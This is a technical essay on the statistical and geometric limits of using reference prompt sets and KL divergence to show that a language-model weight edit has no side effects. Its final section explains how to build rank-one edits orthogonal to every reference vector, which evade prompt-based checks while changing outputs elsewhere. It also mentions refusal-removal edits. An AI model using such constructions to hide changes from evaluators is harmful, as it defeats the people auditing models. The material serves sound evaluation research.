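# How much a reference prompt set can show about the side effects of a weight edit

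## The edit, the prompt set and the claim that nothing else changed

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. A *weight edit* is a deliberate change to some of those numbers after training to alter some behaviour, for example to correct a fact or delete memorised text. The edit's *intended scope* is the set of inputs on which behaviour should change. Any change in behaviour outside that scope is a *side effect*, whether it makes the model better or worse.

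Nobody can run a model on every possible input, so people who edit a model's weights test the edit on a *reference prompt set*, perhaps a hundred ordinary, harmless prompts. They run the original and edited models on these prompts and compute an average distance between the two models' outputs, most often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. When the average is near zero, they say the edit has no side effects.

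The measurement takes little compute and is easy to repeat. The problem is generalizing from a hundred prompts to all the others. How far the result generalizes depends on how an edit acts inside the model, what the distance measures, and what "free of side effects" means, because that phrase covers several different claims.

### From a changed matrix to a changed word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks the next token, either by taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats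 the calculation. Modular's *Logit comparison*, a guide for developers of software that runs models, recommends comparing a model's logits with those of a trusted implementation, since two models can both write plausible text and still differ.

Most of the weights are in matrices. When a vector h reaches a matrix W, the output is Wh. An edit that changes the matrix to W + ΔW changes the output to Wh + ΔWh, so the edit's entire direct effect at that point is the extra term ΔWh. This term varies between prompts because h does, even though ΔW is fixed. In the simplest kind of edit, a rank-one change, ΔW is the product of a column vector u and a row vector v, so the extra term is u multiplied by the dot product of v and h. The edit has no direct effect at this matrix on a prompt whose vectors are at right angles to v, and for vectors of a given length the effect is largest when they line up with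 v.

A reference prompt set can therefore be informative but incomplete, because it measures ΔWh only for the vectors that its own prompts produce.

Knowledge editing, the craft of changing single facts in a trained model, makes the dependence explicit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, write the common recipe as a choice of Δ that minimises

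$$\sum_i \|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \|\Delta k_j\|^2$$

Here the k_i are internal vectors for the facts to change, and the m_i are the outputs that would produce the new facts. The k_j are vectors from a background sample, usually of text such as Wikipedia, and λ sets how heavily the method penalises changes to the outputs for those vectors. So the protection against side effects is itself fitted to a list of examples, before anyone tests the result on another list.

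Two models can behave the same on a set of prompts and still have different weights. In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) damaged small models by adding a known matrix to their weights, then had a second language model choose repairs. In their two-number example, a column of weights starts as (1, 2) and the damage adds (3, 0). Subtracting the damage returns (1, 2), whereas deleting the first component gives (0, 2). Both repairs may remove the fault from the tested outputs, but only the first restores the original weights. They therefore score task recovery, distance from the original weights and preservation of other behaviour separately, and they describe their preservation probes as limited in length and coverage.

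### Who reports these numbers

Knowledge-editing researchers adopted KL because narrower metrics missed side effects. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, give the example of an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome. The standard check at the time compared only the probabilities of the correct token and the newly inserted token, so an edit that also raised the probability of "Vatican" would pass. They proposed measuring KL over the entire vocabulary instead. Liu and colleagues found that answer keys are also unreliable. On one standard dataset, the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct matched the official answers only 21.3% of the time, partly because a model that writes "MIT" gets no credit when the key has the full name. A low score after an edit is therefore weak evidence of side effects, so they compare the edited model with the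 unedited one. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) follows that protocol, reporting KL and the overlap between the two models' top tokens for 200 edits from each of two datasets.

Developers of compressed models use the same measurement for a different purpose. Compression, most often quantization (storing each weight in fewer bits), should leave the model's behavior unchanged, so every difference counts as a side effect. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argued in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* for measuring a compressed model's distance from the original. Across six quantization schemes, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but as many as 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. KL is now routine in this field, partly because it takes so little compute. In *QDA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put a full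 evaluation of one compressed reasoning model at 23 to 86 GPU-hours, while their KL score takes minutes.

In unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data, KL is often part of the training objective. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls KL from the original model, computed on retained data, the standard choice for limiting drift, and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) describes a similar term as a way to preserve usefulness. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses KL as a test on random contexts, and adds a harder control using other contexts where the deleted tokens are still the right continuation. Fine-tuning papers also report KL. *RAISED* (2026), which trains AI agents to resist instructions planted in the material they read, reports a KL of 0.0010 on benign inputs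 and the same top token 99.3% of the time. People who edit a model to stop it refusing requests often report KL too, as *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) does on 100 harmless prompts.

KL deserves some suspicion when it is both the training target and the test. In *CANS*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) rescale a model's neurons to change one behaviour, under a budget that limits the approximate KL on general-purpose reference prompts, and fold the result into the weights. A low KL on those prompts afterwards would mainly confirm that the optimiser kept within the budget. Wu and colleagues call this KL a proxy for preserved capability and say it is not a direct guarantee. Li and colleagues go further and hide their reference texts from the AI agent that designs the compression, because a design tuned on those texts "would score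 higher without being any better".

### KL divergence, total variation and flips

Suppose the original model gives the possible next tokens probabilities p, and the edited model gives them probabilities q. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|$$

KL is the average log ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the original model's. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Total variation (TV) runs from 0 to 1. A *flip* is a cruder measure that records only whether the two models' top choices differ.

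Here is an invented case with a vocabulary of three tokens.

| Next token | Original p | Edited q | p ln(p/q) | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.087 | 0.08 |
| coffee | 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.073 | 0.08 |
| water | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column adds up to a KL of about 0.014 nats. Half the sum of the last column gives a total variation of 0.08. And there is a flip, since "tea" led before the edit and "coffee" leads after it. Under greedy decoding the user sees a different word every time, from a divergence that most people would call tiny. (Whether a given KL produces flips depends heavily on how close the top two tokens were beforehand, which is a matter for the evidence on compressed models.)

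In speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up generation, one model proposes a token and another accepts or rejects it. If the original model proposes the token and the edited model checks it, the chance of acceptance is one minus the total variation, here 92%. *SHq* (2026), a compression paper, reports this acceptance rate over the ten most likely tokens alongside KL.

Definitions of a flip vary. Dutta and colleagues count only answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise their counts on multiple-choice tests by 20 to 40%.

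The direction of KL matters more than its routine use suggests. Suppose a token has probability 0.001 in the original model and 0.05 in the edited one, and all other probabilities shrink in proportion. KL from original to edited is about 0.046 nats, while KL from edited to original is about 0.148, three times as much. The usual direction, original to edited, weights each token by its probability in the original model. It therefore gives little weight to new behaviour that the original model almost never showed, which is a drawback when looking for side effects.

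*Perplexity*, part of the documentation for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, gives figures that help in judging whether a KL value is small. On a standard Wikipedia text, mean KL for Llama 3 8B is about 0.0014 nats at eight bits per weight, 0.031 in a common four-bit format and 0.45 in a two-bit one. When the uncompressed model is scored against itself, mean KL is 0.00055, solely because the program rounds its stored logits to save disk space. This is a *noise floor*, the difference measured when nothing has changed. An edit whose KL is near the floor has had no detectable effect on those texts. Two papers' KL values are hard to compare unless both give this floor.

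Arithmetic errors become a problem when KL is very small. KL cannot be negative, yet llama.cpp lists slightly negative values at some positions when it compares two 16-bit versions of the same model. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) finds that the standard KL calculation in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is least reliable for the compressed models closest to the original, which are the ones whose KL people quote most proudly.

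Averaging can also hide large changes. A mean shift of 0.01 nats over a hundred prompts could come from a shift of 0.01 nats on every prompt, or from a shift of one nat on a single prompt and none on the rest. For the eight-bit Llama 3, the probability of the correct next token fell by 0.019 percentage points on average, but by 24 points at the worst position.

### First tokens, forced answers and free text

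The same prompts can give very different numbers depending on where in the answer the comparison happens.

First-token scoring compares the two models once per prompt, at the point where the answer begins. Liu and colleagues use it, and concede that it leaves out longer-range effects. It suits questions with one-word answers, but it can also be badly misleading, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) documents. In that paper, the original model's first token was, with probability 0.999, a marker that opens a block of private reasoning. This left the fine-tuned model little room to differ, and mean KL at that token was 0.0064. With the reasoning block switched off, mean KL for the same fine-tuned model at the first token of the reply was 1.35, about 200 times larger.

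Teacher forcing compares two models' predictions at every position of an answer. The evaluator feeds both models the same fixed text, so each prediction follows the same preceding words. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses answers that the original model generated greedily and marks each position where the compressed model's top choice differs. In the answer to a request for a database query, the top choice differed at 5 of 446 positions.

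Agreement of 98.9% is close to perfect for single positions, but the compressed model, writing on its own, would depart from the original answer at the first of those five positions, and everything after that could differ. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that in ordinary use, one wrong token diverts the rest of the generation. Teacher forcing hides this by returning the model to the original answer after each disagreement. Mean per-token KL also hides the accumulation. On text drawn from the original model, per-token divergences add up along the answer, so a mean of 0.01 nats per token comes to about 5 nats over 500 tokens.

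The clearest evidence of how much this matters in practice comes from tests of edits' intended effects. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether edited models had learned their new facts. With the correct answer fed in token by token, MEMIT, a standard editing method, scored 0.907 on Llama-3-8B. When the model had to continue from its own words, the score fell to 0.786, and letting it decide where to stop lowered the results further. Researchers have tested side effects this way less often. *KLOD* (2026), for instance, repeats its tests of edit success with free generation on 500 cases but does not repeat its side-effect measurement.

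Free generation lets both models write and compares the results. Users see this kind of text, and some failures appear only there. Li and colleagues add long generations to their KL score because compressed reasoning models can fall into repetition loops late in an answer. Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, reports in *Dynamic 3.0 GGUFs* that a heavily compressed model with 77% top-token agreement scored only 8% when it had to follow the original's greedy output for 32 tokens. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a knowledge edit that barely moved the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on a questionnaire. In free text, the model kept drifting towards Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edited facts concerned those places.

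Comparing freely generated answers from the original and edited models gives ambiguous results. Two random samples from the *unchanged* model will usually differ too, and two differently worded answers may mean the same thing. Somebody has to judge which differences count, which takes far more work than computing a KL score.

### Four claims

"The edit had no side effects" can stand for any of these, in rising order of ambition:

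1. Little changed on these prompts.
2. Little changed on traffic like these prompts, where *traffic* means the inputs that a deployed model receives.
3. Little changed anywhere outside the intended scope.
4. Nothing harmful changed.

A low mean KL nearly establishes that little changed on the prompts themselves, provided the report also includes the noise floor, the scoring method and some information about the worst cases.

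The result extends to user traffic only if the prompts are a random sample of that traffic. In that case, sampling theory can bound the share of inputs on which behaviour changed. Fifty factual questions that a researcher typed in one afternoon are not a random sample of what users send, even if each question looks ordinary.

The claim that nothing changed outside the intended scope differs because it covers inputs that hardly ever occur in traffic. The algebra of ΔWh shows that if no reference prompt produces a vector that lines up with v, the measured KL will be close to zero, however much the edit changes the model's output on other prompts that do.

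KL can't show whether a change is harmful, because it counts improvements and failures alike. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 compressed versions of one Qwen model with the original. Among the 17 versions closest to the original, KL correlated almost perfectly with the number of answers whose correctness changed (a rank correlation of 0.94) but not with the overall benchmark score (0.00). The size of a change doesn't determine its harm either. An edit that makes every reply chattier can produce a high KL and hurt nobody, while a "not" missing from a dosage instruction could hurt someone and barely move the average. The claim that nothing harmful changed therefore does not strictly imply that little changed. That claim comes last because it requires knowing what the changes were and what they would do to people, which no distance between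 distributions can show.

It is useful to ask which of the four claims any evidence about side effects supports. Wu and colleagues describe their measure as a proxy and not a guarantee, which is roughly what their reference prompts can support. Someone who finds no noticeable change on a hundred prompts and reports "no side effects" is making the third or fourth claim with evidence only for the first.

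## What a clean result on n prompts proves about other prompts

Suppose a researcher draws n prompts at random from a deployed model's traffic, runs the original and edited models on each, and sees no change on any of them. The researcher defines "change" in advance, for example as a different greedy answer or a KL divergence above the noise floor. Some share p of the traffic might still produce a change, but the clean result limits how large p can plausibly be.

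A single random prompt misses the change with probability 1 − p. If the prompts are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a large p, that would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at luck of 1 in 20, which gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −2.996. With 100 prompts, the limit is 2.95%. 95% confidence in this limit means that if the edit changed more than 2.95% of traffic, fewer than 5% of random 100-prompt sets would show no change.

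Doctors know the approximation as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. *Certified Control* (2021) includes a similar calculation, in which driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they have a lower death rate than human drivers, who cause one death per 100 million miles.

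| Random prompts, all clean | Upper limit on share of traffic changed | Chance of catching a change that affects 1 prompt in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | nearly 100% |

A random set of 100 prompts comes back clean 99% of the time if an edit damages 1 prompt in 10,000, and every time if it damages none, so a clean result hardly distinguishes the two edits. Lowering the 95% upper limit on the damage rate to one in a million takes about 3 million prompts, all clean. On a service that handles 100 million prompts a day, that rate would still mean 100 damaged replies daily.

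If one prompt in 100 changes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of changed prompts rises from 2.95% to 4.66%, and if two change, it rises to 6.16%. A researcher who drops a single changed prompt as an outlier would therefore report a limit of about 3% instead of 4.66%.

The n in the formula counts *independent* prompts. Reference sets often contain families of near-copies, such as ten questions about the capitals of different countries. If an edit always changes either a whole family or none of it, 100 prompts in ten families count as only ten, and the limit is 26%. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims. The limit is also loose for any small slice of the traffic. If a random sample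 includes ten medical questions and all are clean, the limit for medical questions is again 26%.

### Why a small mean is weaker than it looks

Mean KL contains more information than a count of changed prompts because it reflects the size of every shift, but this doesn't help with rare changes.

A hypothetical edit shifts the output on 1 prompt in 1,000 by 10 nats and leaves the rest unchanged. Ten nats is enough to take a token from near certainty to about 1 chance in 22,000. The mean shift over all traffic is 0.01 nats, a third of the figure in llama.cpp's documentation for an ordinary four-bit version of Llama 3 8B. A random set of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of the affected prompts, which makes the measured mean zero. Most of the other sets contain exactly one, which makes it 0.1 nats. No set of 100 can give the true mean, because even one affected prompt makes the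 result ten times too high.

Error bars don't fix the estimate, because a hundred zeros have no spread and the usual formula gives an interval from zero to zero. KL has no upper limit, so no finite sample can cap its true mean without an assumption about how large the KL on a single prompt can be. A sample can cap the mean total variation, because total variation can't exceed 1. If that mean is m over traffic, the edit must have changed the model's output distribution on at least a share m of the prompts, so a hundred clean prompts cap the mean at the same 2.95%.

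A low mean KL on the sampled prompts doesn't guarantee that few prompts in the whole traffic changed a lot. For that, the researcher would need the mean over all traffic. If that mean were 0.01 nats, at most 1% of prompts could have a KL of 1 nat or more, because a larger share would by itself raise the mean above 0.01.

The largest KL in the set is a better number to report than the mean because it supports a claim about other prompts. If the largest shift among 100 random prompts is 0.04 nats, then by the zero-failure argument, we can be 95% confident that at most 2.95% of traffic shifts by more than that. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, and nobody has to choose a threshold for what counts as a change.

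### Prompts that differ from the traffic

All of these limits assume a random sample of traffic, which most reference sets are not. The damage is easy to calculate if the mismatch has a known size. Suppose that traffic contains no prompt more than w times as often as the source of the reference prompts does. Then the changed prompts, whichever they are, make up at most w times as large a share of traffic as of the reference source:

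$$p_{\text{traffic}} \;\le\; w\,p_{\text{reference}} \;\le\; w\left(1-0.05^{1/n}\right)$$

If questions about code are 1% of the reference source and 20% of traffic, w is at least 20, and the limit from 100 clean prompts rises from 2.95% to at least 59%. Once w reaches 34, the limit passes 100% and the test proves nothing about traffic. Almost no one who reports a KL on harmless prompts could estimate w.

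For kinds of prompt that the source never produces, w is infinite, and a clean result puts no limit on the share that the edit changed. Suppose that 5% of traffic is in languages missing from the reference source, and that the source matches the other 95% perfectly. A clean result on 100 prompts then limits the changed share of all traffic to 7.8%, and an edit that ruined every reply in the missing languages could still produce that result. Adding more prompts from the same source shrinks the 2.8 points that come from the languages it covers, but not the 5 points that come from the missing ones.

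Software testing has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability always depends on the environment it runs in, and that test cases predict performance in use only if they are statistically representative of that use. They saw no way at the time to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

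More recent work allows a clean record in one setting to count as evidence about another, but as much weaker evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car with a clean record in winter that must now drive in summer. A smaller share of summer scenarios are difficult (9% against 14% in their example), so they assume 90% confidence that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. Under the worst prior beliefs consistent with that assumption, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count as much as about 120 clean summer ones. The benefit levels off, so a longer winter record would add little.

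That example is close to the best case for transferring a result, because the new conditions are easier than the old ones. With a reference set of ordinary, harmless prompts, the new conditions are harder. Real traffic includes everything those prompts contain, plus hostile requests, garbled text, very long documents and whatever else people paste in. It would be hard to justify 90% confidence that an edit is no more likely to misfire on real traffic than on the reference set.

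### Prompts that helped to choose the edit

Traffic also drifts, and people run the same reference prompts repeatedly. Balachandran (2026) complains in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that fixed test suites "cannot reflect current traffic and are exhausted by repeated use". Exhaustion is a separate problem from mismatch and affects even a perfect random sample of traffic.

Suppose a researcher tries 200 candidate edits, varying the layer and the strength, and keeps one that left all 100 reference prompts unchanged. Suppose also that each candidate changes 2.95% of traffic. Each then has a 5% chance of a clean result, so about ten of the 200 should be clean by luck. The researcher picks one of the ten and wrongly reports, with 95% confidence, that it changes less than 2.95% of traffic.

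The simplest repair is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% of bad luck among the candidates. Each candidate gets 0.05/200 = 0.00025, and the limit becomes

$$1-0.00025^{1/100} \approx 8.0\%$$

To get back to 2.95%, the researcher would need 277 clean prompts for the chosen edit. Testing that edit on fresh random prompts that weren't used to choose it would take only 100, because those results need no correction.

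The penalty grows slowly with the number of candidates, and even a million would raise the limit only to about 15.5%. But the correction assumes that the researcher fixed the list of candidates before seeing any results. An automated search uses each score to choose the next edit, so a valid correction must also count the candidates it would have tried if the scores had been different. When the edit comes from training directly against the reference prompts, as in some fine-tuning methods, there is no sensible count to divide by.

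Something similar can happen across a whole field. If a hundred teams tune their methods on the same public prompt list and publish only the good results, nobody knows how many candidates were tested on it. The published KL values may all be accurate for that list and still be lower than the KL on new prompts.

### What testing alone can establish

If the prompts are sampled randomly and not reused, the remaining limit on what a clean result can prove is the 3/n rule. Two papers from 1993 explain what the rule implies for software that lives depend on.

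Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the same formula that gives the detection rates above. If a program fails on each input with probability p, it fails at least once in n inputs with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. They apply this to a system that must fail with probability no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take an expected 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel, and a statistically respectable test would take longer.

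Butler and Finelli's argument has an exception that matters for language models. The testing time depends on how many inputs the system receives in use and how fast testers can run them. A system that takes one input a month but handles each test in a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing. They set such systems aside because a flight computer takes ten inputs a second or more. They also note that testers must work out whether each answer was right, which can take longer than running the program. Testers can skip that step when they compare two language models only to see whether the output changed, because the original model supplies the reference answer. Running three million short prompts is feasible for a small model, at least for first-token scores. Finding three million prompts that are a fair sample of traffic is probably harder.

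Looking back on the debate after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, conceded that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible. But they noted that as statistical doubt shrinks, other doubts come to dominate, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the check for correct answers is itself correct. They also objected to readers who claimed they had set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000. In 1993 they had meant to show how much evidence each claim needs, and the amount that is feasible to gather differs from system to system.

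That 1993 paper asks what a clean record predicts about the future. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing has an even chance of running for another t₀. The version for prompts is similar. If every value of p was equally believable beforehand, the probability that the next m random prompts are clean, after n clean ones, is

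$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 100 clean prompts, the chance that the next 100 are all clean is 101/201, or just over half. The chance that the next million are all clean is about 1 in 10,000.

An observer can believe more than this only if they already believed it before the test. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that must have an even chance of lasting a million hours but can be tested for only a thousand. In one of their solutions, the observer has to give the program a 45.8% chance before the test to reach the required 50% after it, so a thousand hours without failure adds only about four percentage points.

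They are particularly wary of repairs, because a fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. The record from before the fix therefore doesn't simply carry over. The only remedy they could see was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Likewise, the evidence for an edited model starts with its own tests, however many years the original model was used satisfactorily.

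### Adding evidence from outside the test

A researcher who already understands how an edit works, and has seen similar edits cause few side effects, can justifiably conclude more from a clean result than the 3/n rule alone supports.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much prior expectations can change the limit. A dye that radiologists have used for years causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new dye's risk at 1.8%, which is twelve times the old dye's known risk and seems implausibly high. If the doctors initially expect the new dye to have the same risk as the old one, and are 95% confident that its risk is less than five times as high, the limit after 167 patients without a reaction falls to 0.11%.

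But the limit depends mostly on the prior. Winkler and colleagues also tried several priors that statisticians use to represent ignorance, and with 167 clean cases the limits ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. When no failures have occurred, the data do very little to correct a bad prior.

They also warn against treating an upper limit as an estimate. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no positives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8% when they used the rule of three's upper limit for the false-alarm rate, and at 5.3% when they used their best estimate of that rate. The upper limit was the cautious figure for false alarms, but it made the disorder look less likely. The 2.95% upper limit is likewise a poor estimate of how much traffic an edit changes, and anyone who uses it in a further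 calculation should check whether a higher or a lower figure is the cautious choice there.

For weight edits, the natural prior evidence is how the same method performed on earlier edits, but such records are short. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for development methods, someone who starts with no opinion and sees ten successes in ten attempts should still give the next attempt a 1 in 12 chance of failure. This assumes that the new edit resembles the old ones in every way that matters.

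Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, study the case closest to a weight edit, in which a new system replaces a trusted one. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. The highest expected failure rate consistent with those beliefs is 11% before any tests. Ten clean tests reduce it to 0.5%, whereas an assessor who started with no opinion would still expect 8.3%. But no number of clean tests lowers this worst-case figure below 1 in 1,000 unless the assessor also grants some chance that both systems never fail.

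They also warn against using what is known about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one. That prior is too optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be at least as good. Suppose there was some chance that the old system failed once in 10 uses. A hundred clean tests would rule that out. If the new system is an improvement, it might fail once in 100 uses, and a hundred tests would still all come back clean more than a third of the time. In one of their examples, after 100,000 clean tests, the worst case is about three times what the old system's prior gives.

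For a weight edit, the weak point is the 90% confidence that the edited model is no worse than the original. The reference prompts were supposed to provide that confidence, but an assessor who takes it from the same clean prompts counts them twice, so it has to come from somewhere else, such as an analysis of which internal vectors the edit acts on.

Another source of evidence is a related model in which the behaviour is common. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, studied how often Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, complies with harmful requests. They took requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. To do this, they blended the model's logits with those of a version edited to stop refusing. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate fell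 roughly along a straight line as the blend approached the original model. Extending the line to the original model sorted the requests as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer attempts.

Butler and Finelli also fitted a straight line, to the logarithm of a program's failure rate as programmers removed its bugs. They objected that a model that is accurate at moderate failure rates may not be accurate at tiny ones, where nobody can check it. Pernice and Aranguri checked their line with 100,000 attempts per request, but they accept that it is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere. Their method also starts from a list of requests that somebody already suspects, which a researcher looking for unknown side effects doesn't have.

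## Constructed edits that leave every reference prompt unchanged

A sampling limit can't show that an edit changed nothing outside its intended scope, because an edit can leave the output on every reference prompt unchanged and still change the output on some other prompt. Anyone who knows some linear algebra can build such an edit if the prompt list is short. For some kinds of model, a theorem from cryptography extends the problem to every list that anyone could feasibly run.

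### A direction that no reference prompt uses

Run all the reference prompts through the original model and collect the vectors k₁, …, k_m that reach one of its matrices, W. Vectors *span* a space if every vector in it is some weighted sum of them. If the collected vectors do not span the space, there is a non-zero vector v at right angles to all of them. Choose any vector u and set ΔW = uvᵀ. For every reference vector,

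$$(W+uv^{\top})k_i = Wk_i + u\,(v\cdot k_i) = Wk_i$$

On the reference prompts, the matrix returns what it returned before, so the later layers receive the same input and the model gives the same probabilities. The mean and largest KL are both zero, and there are no flips. For a different prompt whose vector k has a component along v, the edit shifts the matrix's output by u(v·k). Since u can be arbitrarily large, a perfect score on the reference prompts puts no limit on the size of that shift.

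The smallest interesting case has three dimensions. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let the reference vectors be (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). Then v = (0,0,1) is perpendicular to both. With u = (0,10,0), the edit adds ten times the third component of the input to the second component of the output.

| Input vector | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), reference | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
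| (0, 1, 0), reference | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0), mixture of the two | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8), new | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.6, 8, 0.8) |
| (1, 0, 0.01), almost a reference | (1, 0, 0.01) | (1, 0.1, 0.01) |

If the edit leaves the matrix's output unchanged for two reference vectors, it also does so for every weighted sum of them, such as the mixture in the third row. A finite list of reference vectors therefore covers infinitely many inputs at this matrix. The new vector is only 53 degrees away from the first reference vector, yet the edit changes its output drastically. In the last row, which matters for real models, the output for a reference vector with a slight component along v does change, but 80 times less than the output for the new vector.

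The edit can do harm only if some real text produces a vector with a component along v. Otherwise it has no effect. An editor with a target prompt in mind can meet this condition by choosing v as the part of the target's vector that is orthogonal to every reference vector, which is (0, 0, 0.8) in the example. Because computers round the weights they store, the measured change on the reference prompts would probably be slightly above zero.

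### Counting the free dimensions

In Llama 3 8B, the matrices that the best-known knowledge-editing methods change take vectors with 14,336 components. Each token in a prompt supplies one vector, and m vectors span at most m dimensions. Every token counts because a change at an early one can reach the final prediction through attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. So 100 prompts of 20 tokens each span at most 2,000 dimensions, leaving at least 12,336 in which an edit would not affect those prompts. Even more remain if all the prompts open with the same tokens, since identical openings produce identical vectors. Spanning all 14,336 dimensions would take at least 717 prompts of that length.

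Scoring whole answers by teacher forcing helps a lot, because a hundred answers of 500 tokens supply 50,000 more vectors. That is over three times the number of dimensions, so they probably leave no direction entirely free.

But a tester usually compares the model's outputs and doesn't look at the vectors inside, so some edits can still go unnoticed when the vectors span the space. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, give a formula that shows how many. For a small edit, the mean KL on a reference set is approximately

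$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta$$

where δ lists the changes to all the edited weights. F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the predictions on the reference set are to each combination of weight changes. If δ is a combination to which those predictions are not sensitive, the KL is zero to this approximation.

In Llama 3 8B, the prediction at each position depends on a final vector of 4,096 numbers. Each position can therefore contribute at most 4,096 independent sensitive directions to F, and 100 first-token scores at most 409,600. Each of the matrices above has about 58.7 million weights, so to this approximation, more than 99% of the independent directions in which an editor could slightly change one of them have no effect on the score.

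### Methods that protect a sample of text

Knowledge editors deliberately use the same geometry to protect what the model already knows. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, is an instance of Liu and colleagues' recipe, which penalizes disturbing background text. It treats the matrix as a memory that returns a stored value for each key vector k. Meng and colleagues can't know which keys the model stored during training, so they assume that a random sample of inputs can represent them. For GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, they use 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. They compute a matrix C by averaging kkᵀ over the sample and multiplying by 15,000, which sets the weight of old knowledge relative to new.

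For a single new fact with key k*, their solution reduces to a rank-one edit uvᵀ in which

$$v = C^{-1}k^{*}$$

The inverse divides each component of k*, the new fact's key, by how heavily the sampled text uses that direction. If the text uses one direction 100 times as heavily as another, and k* has equal components along both, the edit is 100 times as large along the rarely used direction. MEMIT therefore concentrates its changes in directions that ordinary text seldom uses, even though nobody is trying to conceal anything. When Meng and colleagues gave old knowledge more weight, the edited model kept more of its original behaviour but learned the new facts less well, and the combined score peaked at a weight of about 10,000.

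In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) replace the penalty with a projection. They stack the vectors from 100,000 Wikipedia facts into a matrix K₀ and look for its *null space*, the set of directions at right angles to all those vectors. They then build a matrix P that keeps only the part of an edit Δ that acts on those directions, and apply ΔP instead of Δ. If the null space is exact, ΔPK₀ = 0, and the layer gives the same output as before the edit for all 100,000 facts.

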